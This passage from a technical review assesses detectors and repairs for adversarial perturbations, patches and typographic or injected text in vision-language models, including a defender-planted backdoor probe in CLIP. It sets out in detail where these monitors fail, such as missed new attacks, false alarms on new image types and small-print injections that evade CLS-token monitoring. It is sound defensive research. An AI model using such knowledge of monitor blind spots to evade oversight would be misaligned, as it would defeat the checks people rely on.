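The first term grows when the copy is inaccurate, and the second grows when many features are active, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions. A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries of a.

Pach and colleagues tested whether these features are simpler than the original units. For each feature and unit, they averaged the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activated it strongly. A feature that responds to a single concept scores close to 1. At five places in CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the place and the type and size of SAE. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features outscored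 the original units. People shown the images for two units picked the higher-scoring one as more focused 82.8% of the time.

Those tests concern objects and scenes. An SAE trained on ordinary images might still lack features that respond to perturbations.

### How SAEgis turns features into an alarm

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents SAEgis, a detector that uses TopK SAEs trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The SAEs were trained with 500,000 samples at nine places across the vision encoder, the projector and the language model, and the model itself was left unchanged. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be active for any one token.

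To find the features that respond to attacks and build an alarm from them, they used five steps.

1. For each image x and feature i, they computed scoreᵢ(x) = maxₜ aᵢₜ · log(1 + nᵢ), where aᵢₜ is the feature's strength at image token t and nᵢ is the number of tokens at which it is active.
2. They averaged each feature's score over attacked images and over clean ones, and subtracted the clean average from the attacked one.
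3. They kept the 256 features with the largest differences.
4. For a new image with T tokens, the detector counts how many of the 256 are active at each token and takes the average, N(x) = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ 1(aᵢₜ > 0), where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
5. The detector raises an alarm if N(x) is above the 98th percentile for clean images, in line with its 2% target for false alarms.

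Suppose one feature reaches a strength of 4 but is active at only 3 tokens, and another reaches 1.5 but is active at 99. Their scores are 4 × log(3 + 1) ≈ 5.5 and 1.5 × log(99 + 1) ≈ 6.9. Multiplying by the number of tokens instead of the logarithm would give 12 and 148.5, and features that respond to a small, concentrated attack would rarely get onto the list. If the widespread feature averages 6.5 on attacked images and 1.5 on clean ones, it stays on the list because the difference is 5.0. A fur feature that averages 5.2 on attacked images and 5.0 on clean ones is removed because the difference is only 0.2.

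Suppose an image has four tokens, at which 3, 5, 2 and 6 of the selected features are active. N is then 16/4 = 4. If 98% of the clean images had values of 2.5 or less, this image triggers the alarm. For comparison, if all features were active equally often, N would be about 0.5, because 64 features are active at each token and the 256 selected features are 1/128 of the total.

The main version of SAEgis does this at the first and eleventh layers of the vision encoder and at the end of the projector, then averages the three counts. A simpler version uses only the projector. The developers chose these places and the number of features, 256, in preliminary tests on FOA-Attack, with features selected on photographs and tested on medical images. The main tests include this same combination, so that result may slightly overstate the method's performance. With fewer than 128 features, recall became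 unstable.

### Familiar images and new ones

For the main tests, the developers used two collections of everyday images, NIPS17 and LLaVA-Instruct, and one of medical images. From each collection, they used 800 clean and 100 attacked images to select the features, 100 clean images to set the threshold, and 100 clean and 100 attacked images for testing. The attacks were SSA-CWA, from 2023, and two stronger ones from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The two newer attacks are targeted, unlike most of the attacks used to test embedding detectors.

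The developers compared SAEgis with a "dense" detector that uses the raw activations at the same three places. This detector averages the activations of clean and attacked images separately, then classifies a new image by its cosine similarity to the two averages. They also tested PIP, an earlier detector that uses the language model's attention while the model answers an irrelevant question. The table gives average F1 scores.

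| Detector | Same images and attack | New type of image | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three places | 97.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Dense, three places | 98.0% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| PIP | 95.0% | 79.4% | 89.3% |

The dense detector did slightly better than SAEgis on familiar images, mainly because it caught more of the attacks on medical images. It also did slightly better on new attacks. SAEgis did much better only when the type of image changed.

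The precision figures show that the problem was false alarms. With 100 attacked and 100 clean images, the number of false alarms is the number of attacks caught multiplied by (1 − precision)/precision. When the developers selected features on medical images and tested SAEgis on FOA-Attack in NIPS17, it caught every attack with a precision of 81.9%. That gives 100 × 0.181/0.819 ≈ 22 false alarms per 100 clean images, eleven times the target. The next table applies the same calculation to all four changes of image type for FOA-Attack.

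| Set up on → tested on | SAEgis: caught / false alarms | Dense: caught / false alarms | PIP: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → medical | 92 / 1 | 100 / 4 | 84 / 2 |
| LLaVA-Instruct → medical | 93 / 2 | 100 / 43 | 83 / 2 |
| Medical → NIPS17 | 100 / 22 | 100 / 78 | 67 / 2 |
| Medical → LLaVA-Instruct | 99 / 16 | 100 / 96 | 28 / 2 |

Across all three attacks, SAEgis averaged about 8 false alarms per 100 clean images of a new type, while the dense detector averaged about 47. In the worst case, the dense detector flagged almost every image, so its perfect recall does not show that it could distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

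PIP's figures imply exactly 2 false alarms in each of its 27 tests. That number would normally vary between tests if the threshold had been set on separate clean images, so PIP's threshold may have been fitted to the test images. If so, its reported false-alarm rate is lower than it would be in use.

Most of SAEgis's false alarms occurred when a detector set up on medical images was tested on everyday ones, and the attacks may be the reason. If M-Attack and FOA-Attack used ordinary photographs as targets, an attacked X-ray would acquire some of the features of a photograph, and a detector set up on such images would partly learn to flag photographs. With SSA-CWA, the same two transfers produced only 3 and 2 false alarms.

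A change of image type can also make the projector-only version flag too many clean images or miss attacks. After the developers set it up on LLaVA-Instruct with SSA-CWA, it flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical images, because these activated the selected features more than the everyday images had. When they selected features using M-Attack instead, the medical images activated them less, so the threshold was too high and recall was only 66%. Resetting the threshold on clean medical images should help in both cases, but a defender would first have to notice that the images had changed. Resetting a threshold can also lower recall, as it did for the LID score on satellite images.

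A real service would probably face new images and new attacks together. The SAEgis tests changed only one at a time, so the scores in the table are likely higher than they would be in real use.

### Early layers cope better with new attacks

SAEgis selected features using SSA-CWA, then tested them on two new attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The projector had done well until then but failed badly in this test. The table gives recall on M-Attack, with at most 4 false alarms per 100 clean images in every case.

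| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA-Instruct | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, first vision layer | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAE features, projector | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAE features, three places | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Dense, projector | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Dense, three places | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The developers' explanation is that different attacks leave similar fine textures in the pixels but change the apparent content of the image in different ways. An early-layer feature that responds to one attack's texture will therefore often respond to another's. At the projector, the features mostly represent what the image seems to show, which depends on the attack.

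The selected features fit this account. In the first layer, the lists of 256 features for the three attacks overlapped substantially. Deeper in the model, the list for SSA-CWA overlapped less and less with the lists for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which remained very similar to each other. M-Attack and FOA-Attack also work in similar ways, so a detector that transfers between them would be weak evidence that detectors can handle new attacks in general.

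At the projector, the clean NIPS17 images had much the same counts as before, but the counts for M-Attack overlapped with them, so no threshold would have separated the two. The selected features did not distinguish the attacked images from the clean ones, which is a more serious failure than a badly placed threshold.

Adding the projector to other layers still improved the results. On medical images, the first vision layer alone caught 83% of the M-Attack images, the eleventh 56% and the projector 30%. The eleventh layer and the projector together caught 88%, and all three together caught 90%. The layers probably make different mistakes. An attacked image that falls just short of the threshold at each layer can stand out in the average, and a clean image with a high count at one layer may have a low count at another.

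However, a perturbation signal in the first layer may require little processing by the encoder. Tokens there have been through only one round of attention and one MLP, and a good pixel-noise detector might pick up the same texture. A standard wavelet method matched the CLIP-based detector A4D on one noisy attack, but the SAEgis tests include no pixel-noise detector.

### Do the features need to be sparse?

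SAEs have often disappointed as detectors in language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ones built on raw activations across 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods did not improve the average result, even when training data were scarce or unbalanced. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, SAE classifiers often generalised worse than plain logistic regression.

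Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts. Linear probes (linear classifiers trained on activations) were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

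The SAEgis results instead favor sparse features, possibly because the dense detector in those tests was weak. It only compares a new image with two averages, whereas a trained linear probe can give less weight to directions that vary with the type of image. VoteAlign, which also uses dense activations, made no errors when moved from photographs to satellite images. Its attacks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the result makes sparsity seem less essential. A fair test would compare SAEgis with a trained linear probe on the same layers and the same 900 images.

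SAEs may also be better at detecting perturbations than harmful intent. Intent depends on the combined meaning of many words, and an SAE may have no feature for it. A recurring texture is simpler and appears at many tokens, so a few hundred features may be enough to represent it. This would explain why *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports F1 scores of around 80% when the features are selected using 800 clean images and as few as 10 attacked ones.

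The SAE's reconstruction error, by contrast, carried almost no signal. Although the SAE learned from ordinary images, it can combine its 32,768 directions in a huge number of ways, and apparently it rebuilds attacked activations about as well as clean ones, only with different features. In the GeoDetect experiments, attacked embeddings were rebuilt poorly.

### Planting a probe in CLIP

A defender can also skip the SAE and calculate a single direction that responds to attacks. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a backdoor, a hidden change to a model that makes a secret trigger produce an output of the attacker's choice. Here the defender plants the backdoor, and the trigger is the typical effect of a perturbation attack.

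They changed one matrix, W, the second of the two in the MLP of layer 6 in CLIP ViT-B/16. Let h be the CLS token's activation just before W.

1. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with PGD at a budget of 1/255 and averaged the change in h. Call this average shift Δ.
2. They found the 256 directions along which h is smallest for clean images.
3. They combined these into a trigger direction t, proportional to Σⱼ (vⱼ·Δ/σⱼ²) vⱼ, where vⱼ is one of the 256 directions and σⱼ² is the total squared size of the clean activations along it.
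4. They chose an output direction y, based on CLIP's embedding of the phrase "a white teapot" and restricted to 32 directions in which the clean output of W is smallest.
5. They replaced W with W′ = W + ytᵀ/‖t‖².

Clean images barely trigger the probe because t lies in directions along which these images vary little. Dividing each shift by σⱼ² strengthens this effect. For example, if attacks shift h by 0.4 along each of two directions, and σ² is 4 for one and 0.5 for the other, the weights are 0.4/4 = 0.1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so t points almost entirely along the lower-variance direction. The Mahalanobis distance in GeoDetect makes a similar adjustment.

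The detector measures the output of the edited matrix along ŷ, a vector of length one in the direction of y. With t̂ as the corresponding vector for t, the score is

p(x) = ŷ·Wh + (‖y‖/‖t‖)(t̂·h).

Wang and colleagues set the lengths of y and t to 40 and 5, so the edit multiplies the activation along t̂ by 8. It would add 0.4 to the score of a clean image with an activation of 0.05 in that direction, and 4.8 to the score of an attacked image with an activation of 0.6. The alarm threshold is 1.93.

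Before the edit, the scores of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images from STL-10 overlapped substantially. Afterwards, the clean scores remained near zero and the attacked ones were much higher. This comparison exaggerates the edit's effect, because the earlier score measures only the teapot direction, and there was no reason to expect attacks to affect that direction. The information was already in h, and a defender could calculate t̂·h without changing the network. In effect, the backdoor is a linear probe whose weights come from a formula, which explains why replacing the teapot with a sports car, a chair or a cat made almost no difference.

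The probe's position mattered far more. Moving it to an earlier or later layer considerably reduced the accuracy of the defended model under attack. SAEgis got its most transferable signal from the first layer, but it reads image tokens, which contain the texture from the start, whereas the CLS token probably needs several layers to gather enough of that texture.

### How often does the probe catch attacks?

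Wang and colleagues call the probe's AUCs "consistently high" across models and attacks, but they do not state its recall at their threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for clean ImageNet photographs, so about 5% of similar images should cause false alarms. They used the same threshold for all 16 datasets, which range from pet photographs to satellite and medical images. The SAEgis results suggest that the false-alarm rate would vary among these datasets.

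The accuracy figures do give a rough lower limit on the detector's recall. The defence repairs an image by adding a small perturbation of its own, but only if the detector flags that image. On STL-10, accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 93.4%, so the detector must have flagged at least 88.6% of the attacked images, unless the edit itself protected some of them.

Averaged over the 16 datasets, accuracy under attack at a budget of 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. By the same reasoning, average recall was at least 51%. It was probably much higher, because CLIP would misclassify many of the images even if they were perfectly repaired.

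Most of the gain in accuracy depends on how the repair works: it first pushes the image's embedding away from its current position, then pulls its activations toward those of clean images. Without the initial push, accuracy under attack was only 22.3%. R-TPT, a defence that adapts CLIP's prompts for every image without checking for attacks, reached 51.2%, almost the same as the full defence with the probe. R-TPT took about 176 milliseconds per image, while Wang and colleagues' method averaged 31 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The main benefit of detection here is speed on clean images, which take 3.75 milliseconds, compared with 3.37 for ordinary CLIP.

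Larger perturbations reduced the benefit. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy on general object datasets was 57.2% under PGD and 35.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. On scene and place datasets, it was 22.4% and 8.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested the defence on captions written by LLaVA, a multimodal model with a CLIP encoder, against M-Attack and FOA-Attack at 16/255. On a scale where captions of clean images score 100, the defence raised the average from 21.1 to 24.6 for M-Attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for FOA-Attack. They describe the detection AUCs for these attacks as high too, so the weak point is probably the repair, which a monitor that only blocks suspicious images would not need.

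### Patches that cover part of an image

An adversarial patch concentrates the attack in one area, where the attacker can change the pixels as much as they like. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, look for the tokens that the patch covers. Before the first layer, the defence converts each token's vector into proportions p that add up to 1. It compares them with the average proportions q at the same position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

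JSD = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), with m = (p + q)/2 and H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and at most log 2 (about 0.69). The defence randomly alters the 2 to 8 tokens with the highest values, for example by shrinking them, to remove the attack's effect.

The defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues raised a ViT-B/16 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet images with a 40-pixel-wide patch from 3.6% to 78.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 80.5% to 80.1%. They do not report how often the defence finds the right tokens. The figures need confirmation, since one accuracy in their tables is 100.3% and the results for two different attacks are almost identical. They tested ordinary image classifiers and leave multimodal models to future work. The defence examines tokens before they have exchanged any information, so it is closer to inspecting the pixels than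 to examining how the encoder has interpreted them.

SAE features can respond to patches too. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images. They trained SAEs only on activations from clean runs, then switched a patch on and off and found several features that rose and fell with it. To detect patches, however, they used a dense linear probe in an early layer of the language model. In π0.5, one of the robot models, the probe detected 82% to 85% of the camera frames with a patch, with false-positive rates of 0.4% to 0.7%.

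The same probe flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, but only 5.7% of those with a white patch and 2.2% of those with a black one. It apparently responds to noisy texture, whether or not the patch was optimised to mislead the robot. But a harmful patch need not look like noise. When Horiba and colleagues inserted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper ten times during each run, the robot succeeded in 4.4% of runs, compared with 26.0% with the optimised patch and 54.4% without an attack. A separate probe they trained to detect the gripper picture wrongly flagged 9.45% of clean frames in tests.

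## Where does an encoder hold the text it reads, and can that raise an alarm?

A typographic attack, such as a sticky note with a word on it, leaves none of the traces that reveal a perturbation. The image is an ordinary photograph with normal textures, and its embedding may lie well within the usual region, so a detector has to pick up the writing itself. CLIP must represent that writing somewhere, or the attack would not work. Researchers have spent five years finding out where, mostly to stop the text from affecting CLIP's answers. Their results are also relevant to whether a monitor could detect the text, although few of their experiments measured detection directly.

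### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

The search began in 2021, when Goh and colleagues found a single unit in CLIP that responded both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". They named such units multimodal neurons. OpenAI described another that responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", which explains why dollar signs over a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

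A multimodal neuron makes a poor alarm because it responds in much the same way to a harmless piggy bank and to the dollar signs. A monitor needs a feature that responds to writing but not to the object the writing names. The neurons also have no direct counterparts in the vision transformers that most multimodal models now use because, as The Decoder reported, all the experiments used RN50x4, a convolutional version of CLIP.

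### Spelling fits into a small part of the embedding

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP represents a word's spelling separately from its meaning. Using only the image encoder, they first compared the embeddings of pictures of printed words, such as "playground", with those of photographs. The correct word was the closest match for 15.58% of scene photographs and 10.58% of ImageNet photographs. Random guessing among the 365 scene types or 1,000 ImageNet categories would be right less than 0.3% of the time. The encoder therefore places printed words near photographs of what they name more often than chance, but not reliably.

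CLIP could also match pictures of random letters with the right string. It chose correctly among 20,000 nonsense strings 61.77% of the time, compared with 76.38% for real words. CLIP had probably never seen those strings in training, so its representation of letters must be at least partly separate from meaning.

To separate the two, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W that projects the embedding onto a smaller set of directions. One version had to keep the spelling and lose the scene. Its training pulled a photograph with a word pasted on it toward that word and pushed it away from the original photograph. The other version had to do the reverse. In both cases, the penalty

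‖I − WWᵀ‖

kept the chosen directions at right angles to each other, so that W could select and rotate information but not stretch it. When they left out the penalty, both versions did much worse.

The spelling version worked best with 64 of the embedding's 512 dimensions. It identified a pasted word among about 20,000 candidates 90.3% of the time, up from 62.57% for the full embedding, but could barely classify the photograph underneath. The version without spelling identified the pasted word only 0.18% of the time. It classified 40.62% of photographs with pasted words correctly, up from 33.04% for the full embedding, but its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 56.72% to 50.37%, so the separation was not perfect.

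Those 64 dimensions look promising for a monitor because they encode what the text says and little about the scene. But Materzyńska and colleagues used them to identify which word an image contained, not to detect whether it contained one. The projection also runs only after the encoder has finished, on a final embedding that many multimodal models don't use.

### The written word appears halfway through the encoder

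Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the text back through the layers of five CLIP-style vision transformers. They took ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 categories, and pasted the name of a wrong category at a random place on each one. For every layer, they then trained two linear probes on the CLS token's activation h, each of the form

ŷ = wᵀh + b.

One probe had to identify the object, and the other had to identify the pasted word. At the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in all five models.

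The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe's accuracy stayed low until about halfway through the network and then rose sharply. Attention blocks raised accuracy for both, and MLP blocks tended to lower it. The CLS token can gain image content only through attention, so the sharp rise suggests that a few attention heads in the second half of the network copy the word into it.

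The 99% figure shows that the information is present, but it is not a detection rate. The word probe always outputs one of the 100 words it was trained on, even for a photograph with no text.

### Which attention heads carry the text

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues defined a typographic attention score. For one head, let Aₜ(x) be the weight that the CLS token gives to patch t in image x, and let 1(t) be 1 if that patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The score is

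T = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(t) Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ].

The fraction in brackets leaves out the weight that the CLS token gives to itself, so it is the share of the attention to patches that falls on text. The score sums these shares over all images. If the CLS token gives 0.4 to itself, 0.1 to each of two background patches and 0.4 to a patch with lettering, the share is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%.

They added words along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs that had very little text, then calculated each head's score. In the smallest model, ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the area with the added words. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe improved sharply only after the layers that contain those heads.

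A head might attend to text without passing the word on, so Hufe and colleagues tested its effect by changing the attention weights. They set the CLS token's weight on itself to a chosen value α and rescaled the weights on the patches, A*, to fill the rest:

A^α = [α, (1 − α) · A*/‖A*‖],

where ‖A*‖ is the sum of the patch weights. At α = 1, nothing from the patches reaches the CLS token through these heads. At α = 0, all the weight goes to the patches. Typographic attacks became less effective as α rose and more effective as it fell. The researchers changed nothing else, so these heads do transmit the word.

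Dyslexify, the defence, removes such heads from the path to the CLS token:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Set the next head's contribution to the CLS token to zero, leaving the patch tokens unchanged.
3. Keep the change if it improves accuracy on attacked images, and otherwise skip the head.
4. Stop when accuracy on clean images would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

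The procedure removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of 576 in the largest model. The highest proportion was 10.1%, in ViT-L.

### One head as a text detector

Attention weights add up to 1, so a text head's attention has to go somewhere even when the image contains no text. Hufe and colleagues suggest that it then goes to the CLS token, which acts as a sink. If so, the total weight on the patches, ‖A*‖, should be high for images with text and low for others, and a monitor could use this total to detect text without any training.

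They tried this with head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, the model's highest-scoring head. Its attention to the patches separated ImageNet-100 photographs with added words from the originals with an AUC of 88.7%, so in about one of every nine pairs of an altered photograph and an original, the original had the higher value.

Some of those apparent errors were correct detections of text. The values for the original images formed two clusters, and the researchers inspected the higher one by hand and found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright notices. The test counted these images as free of text, so the AUC probably understates how well the head detects writing. Flagging a watermark is still a false alarm if the goal is to catch attacks, and such false alarms are common with pictures from the web.

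A linear classifier trained on the same task reached an AUC of 100%, but it is the less trustworthy of the two detectors. It labelled many original images that contained real writing as free of text. Apparently it had learned the look of the pasted words, which came in only three typefaces (Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial), so it could easily miss a handwritten note. Horiba and colleagues' patch probe had a similar weakness: it caught noisy patches but missed plain ones.

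Hufe and colleagues do not report the head's recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but it is probably low. If the values for both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 88.7% would mean a recall of about 27% at a 1% false-positive rate. The cluster of watermarked originals probably makes the actual recall lower.

Harmless text would also set off such an alarm more often in some kinds of image than in others. X-rays often carry a letter such as "R" to mark the side of the body, so a monitor that flags any lettering would stop many routine X-rays. Hufe and colleagues found that word probes worked better in a CLIP model for chest X-rays than in one for skin lesions, and they suggest that these markers in the training images may be why.

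### Suppressing the text instead

Most of the evidence about these heads comes from attempts to correct CLIP's answers. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the ImageNet-100 photographs with pasted words by 16.74 to 22.06 points, depending on the model, and lowered it by less than 1 point on the clean ones. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of objects with real handwritten labels, it raised ViT-B's accuracy from 53.89% to 85.00%. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, added text had lowered accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back up to 81.4%.

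Hufe and colleagues selected the heads using printed words, but removing them also weakened handwritten attacks. The heads therefore seem to respond to a wider range of writing than the linear classifier did, which matters for detection too.

Removing them also removes much of CLIP's ability to read. On a word-recognition test with a short list of possible answers, ViT-B's accuracy fell by 30.5 points to 25.03%. A simpler method, using software to find text in the pixels and blur it, beat Dyslexify against the printed attacks on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points. It changed accuracy on clean photographs by at most 0.3 points.

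*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), which later work uses as a baseline, adds a learned token to the text that CLIP compares with the image, such as "a photo of a dog". Accuracy on real typographic attacks was 63.11% with the token at the beginning of the text and 55.69% with it at the end, compared with 46.82% for ordinary CLIP. The method doesn't help a monitor detect attacks, because it changes how CLIP represents the category names and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It also can't protect a multimodal model that uses only CLIP's image encoder.

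Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed text through SAE features instead of whole heads. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They then selected every feature j whose average activation fⱼ was higher by at least a threshold τ on images with added text than on clean ones:

E[fⱼ | text] > E[fⱼ | no text] + τ.

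They added features with similar directions, bringing the total to 495, or about 1%. Setting these to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The next table compares the results on three sets of typographic attacks.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
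| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The selection rule closely resembles the one in SAEgis, so the 495 features could serve as a text alarm in the same way, but Joseph and colleagues tested them only as a repair. An alarm might have more features to choose from, because it could also use features that respond reliably to text but affect the output too little to help with repair. In the deeper layers, only about 10% to 15% of features strongly shifted CLIP's output toward particular concepts when the researchers amplified them.

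They also found that the CLS token activates few SAE features in the early layers and many more from around layer 6 or 7 of 12. The word probes in Dyslexify improve at a similar depth, though the two findings may have different causes.

### Finding text heads with less labelled data

Dyslexify needs the correct category of every image, because it checks accuracy after each head it removes. Two methods from 2026 avoid this. In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, proposed looking at what a head passes on as well as where it attends. They choose a random direction u in the head's output and calculate how strongly each patch j points along it, Vⱼ. With Aⱼ as the attention to that patch and F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ as the head's total output along u, the effect of slightly more attention to patch j is

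Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.3 to a patch with lettering, 0.1 to sky, 0.4 to fur and 0.2 to the CLS token, and that V is 5, 3, 0.5 and 0 for these. Then F = 2, and the effects are 0.9 for the lettering, 0.1 for the sky and −0.6 for the fur. The method sets negative values to zero and averages the text patches and the other patches separately, which gives 0.9 and 0.05. The text attribution score is the text's share of their sum, 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. The fur received the most attention, but its effect along this direction was set to zero. Dyslexify's score would not reflect this difference.

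A random direction usually represents nothing in particular, but a head's output has few dimensions, so some of the many random directions should be close to one that represents text. The method averages each head's scores and selects the heads whose average is at least one standard deviation above their layer's mean. It needs 1,280 images with text added at known places and takes less than a minute per model on one GPU.

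The same team's second method, from November, can do without added text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a variant of an SAE with a separate encoder for each attention head, so that every feature belongs to one head. They then took the N images that activate a feature most and computed a clarity score, the average similarity between their CLIP embeddings uᵢ:

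CS = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ).

A feature scores high when the images it responds to resemble one another, as they do for a Siamese cat feature. Text features score low because they respond to book covers, shop signs and watermarks, which have little in common except lettering. Heads whose features have unusually low scores are probably text heads.

The clarity score can make a text feature look as focused as a cat feature, because CLIP embeds different photographs close together when they contain the same word. When the researchers scored heads on images that repeated the same five words, the correlation between the ranking and the heads' measured effect fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16.

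Both methods suppress the selected heads by moving all of the CLS token's attention to itself, which is the α = 1 setting from Dyslexify. The table gives the accuracies the teams reported, averaged over five CLIP models. The last column shows results on photographs to which an image generator added realistic text, such as signs and speech bubbles.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 attacks | Generated text |
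|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Random directions (July) | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Clarity score (November) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity score, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

Liu and colleagues ran the older defences themselves for this comparison, and Hufe and colleagues report a somewhat higher average for Dyslexify on RTA-100 (68.5%) than Liu and colleagues measured. The largest gain from the clarity score was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the photographs with handwritten notes. The gains depend on which heads are suppressed. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the same number of heads at random, average accuracy on the generated text changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.9 to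 11.6 points.

Scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of text heads as real words in ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.98, and a similar ranking in ViT-H/14, with a correlation of 0.79. The heads evidently respond to the shapes of writing, whether or not anyone could read it. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border worked about as well as words for identifying the important heads, so some of them may respond to borders in general, and an alarm built on them could flag a framed picture.

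### A repair that works like an alarm

The last row of the table comes from the closest thing to an alarm in either paper. Instead of suppressing the text heads on every image, this version measures how much each head adds to the CLS token,

φ(x) = ‖(Σₜ aₜvₜ)W_O‖,

where aₜ is the attention to token t, vₜ is the content that the head takes from it and W_O is the matrix that writes the result into the CLS token. The method suppresses the head only if

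(φ(x) − μ)/σ > θ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on clean images. This reduced the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points and kept most of the protection.

These triggers would make a poor alarm at the thresholds Liu and colleagues chose. They tuned θ for accuracy on attacked images, which gave values between 0.25 and 1.5. If φ followed a bell curve on clean images, a head would exceed the lowest threshold on about 40% of them and the highest on about 7%. Liu and colleagues write that clean images rarely trigger the suppression, but they do not report how often. Many false triggers are acceptable in a repair, because suppressing a text head on a photograph without text hardly affects the answer, but in an alarm that blocks images, each false trigger would block a clean image.

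Liu and colleagues calculated μ and σ on clean photographs from ImageNet-100, the same collection in which Hufe and colleagues found watermarks. Any text in these photographs raises both μ and σ, which makes real attacks look less unusual. Calibrating on images without text would increase recall but also cause more false alarms on watermarks.

### When the language model receives the patch tokens

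Dyslexify stops the text heads from writing to the CLS token but leaves the patch tokens unchanged. Multimodal models such as LLaVA pass those patch tokens to the language model, so the method may be less useful for these models, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge.

Liu and colleagues tried to extend their repairs to the encoders inside Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Many such encoders have no CLS token, so in both papers they set the output of the selected heads to zero at every token. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about pictures that contained misleading text. In the July tests, the largest gain was for Gemma-3 12B on the easiest questions, where accuracy rose 2.36 points, from 49.91% to 52.27%. InternVL3.5 hardly changed in either paper. For Gemma-3 12B, zeroing the selected heads worked better than zeroing random ones only on the hard questions, with about equal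 results on the easy and medium ones.

The likely reason is that patches with lettering don't need text heads. The CLS token relies on these heads to collect the word from elsewhere in the image, so removing a few of them blocks it. A patch that covers part of a word already contains its strokes, and the language model can put the letters together itself.

An alarm needs only one place where the text leaves a clear signal, while a repair has to remove the text from every path to the language model. If the encoder has a CLS token, a monitor can read the attention of its text heads even when the projector later discards that token. In ViT-B, the best head is halfway through the network, so a monitor could raise the alarm before the encoder has finished.

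A detector that monitors the CLS token's attention may still miss text that the language model reads from the patch tokens. For example, an injection can be a paragraph of small print at the edge of a screenshot, which might barely change that attention. Hufe and colleagues used single words that name an object, so the AUC of 88.7% does not cover this case.

Encoders without a CLS token need an alarm that works on patches. Liu and colleagues tried to locate text patches in CLIP with a single average direction for text, but the AUCs ranged from 37% to 65%, little better than guessing. Probes based on individual features reached 74% to 92%. Different text features respond to different words, so averaging them loses much of the signal. A patch monitor should therefore keep many features, as SAEgis does for perturbations.

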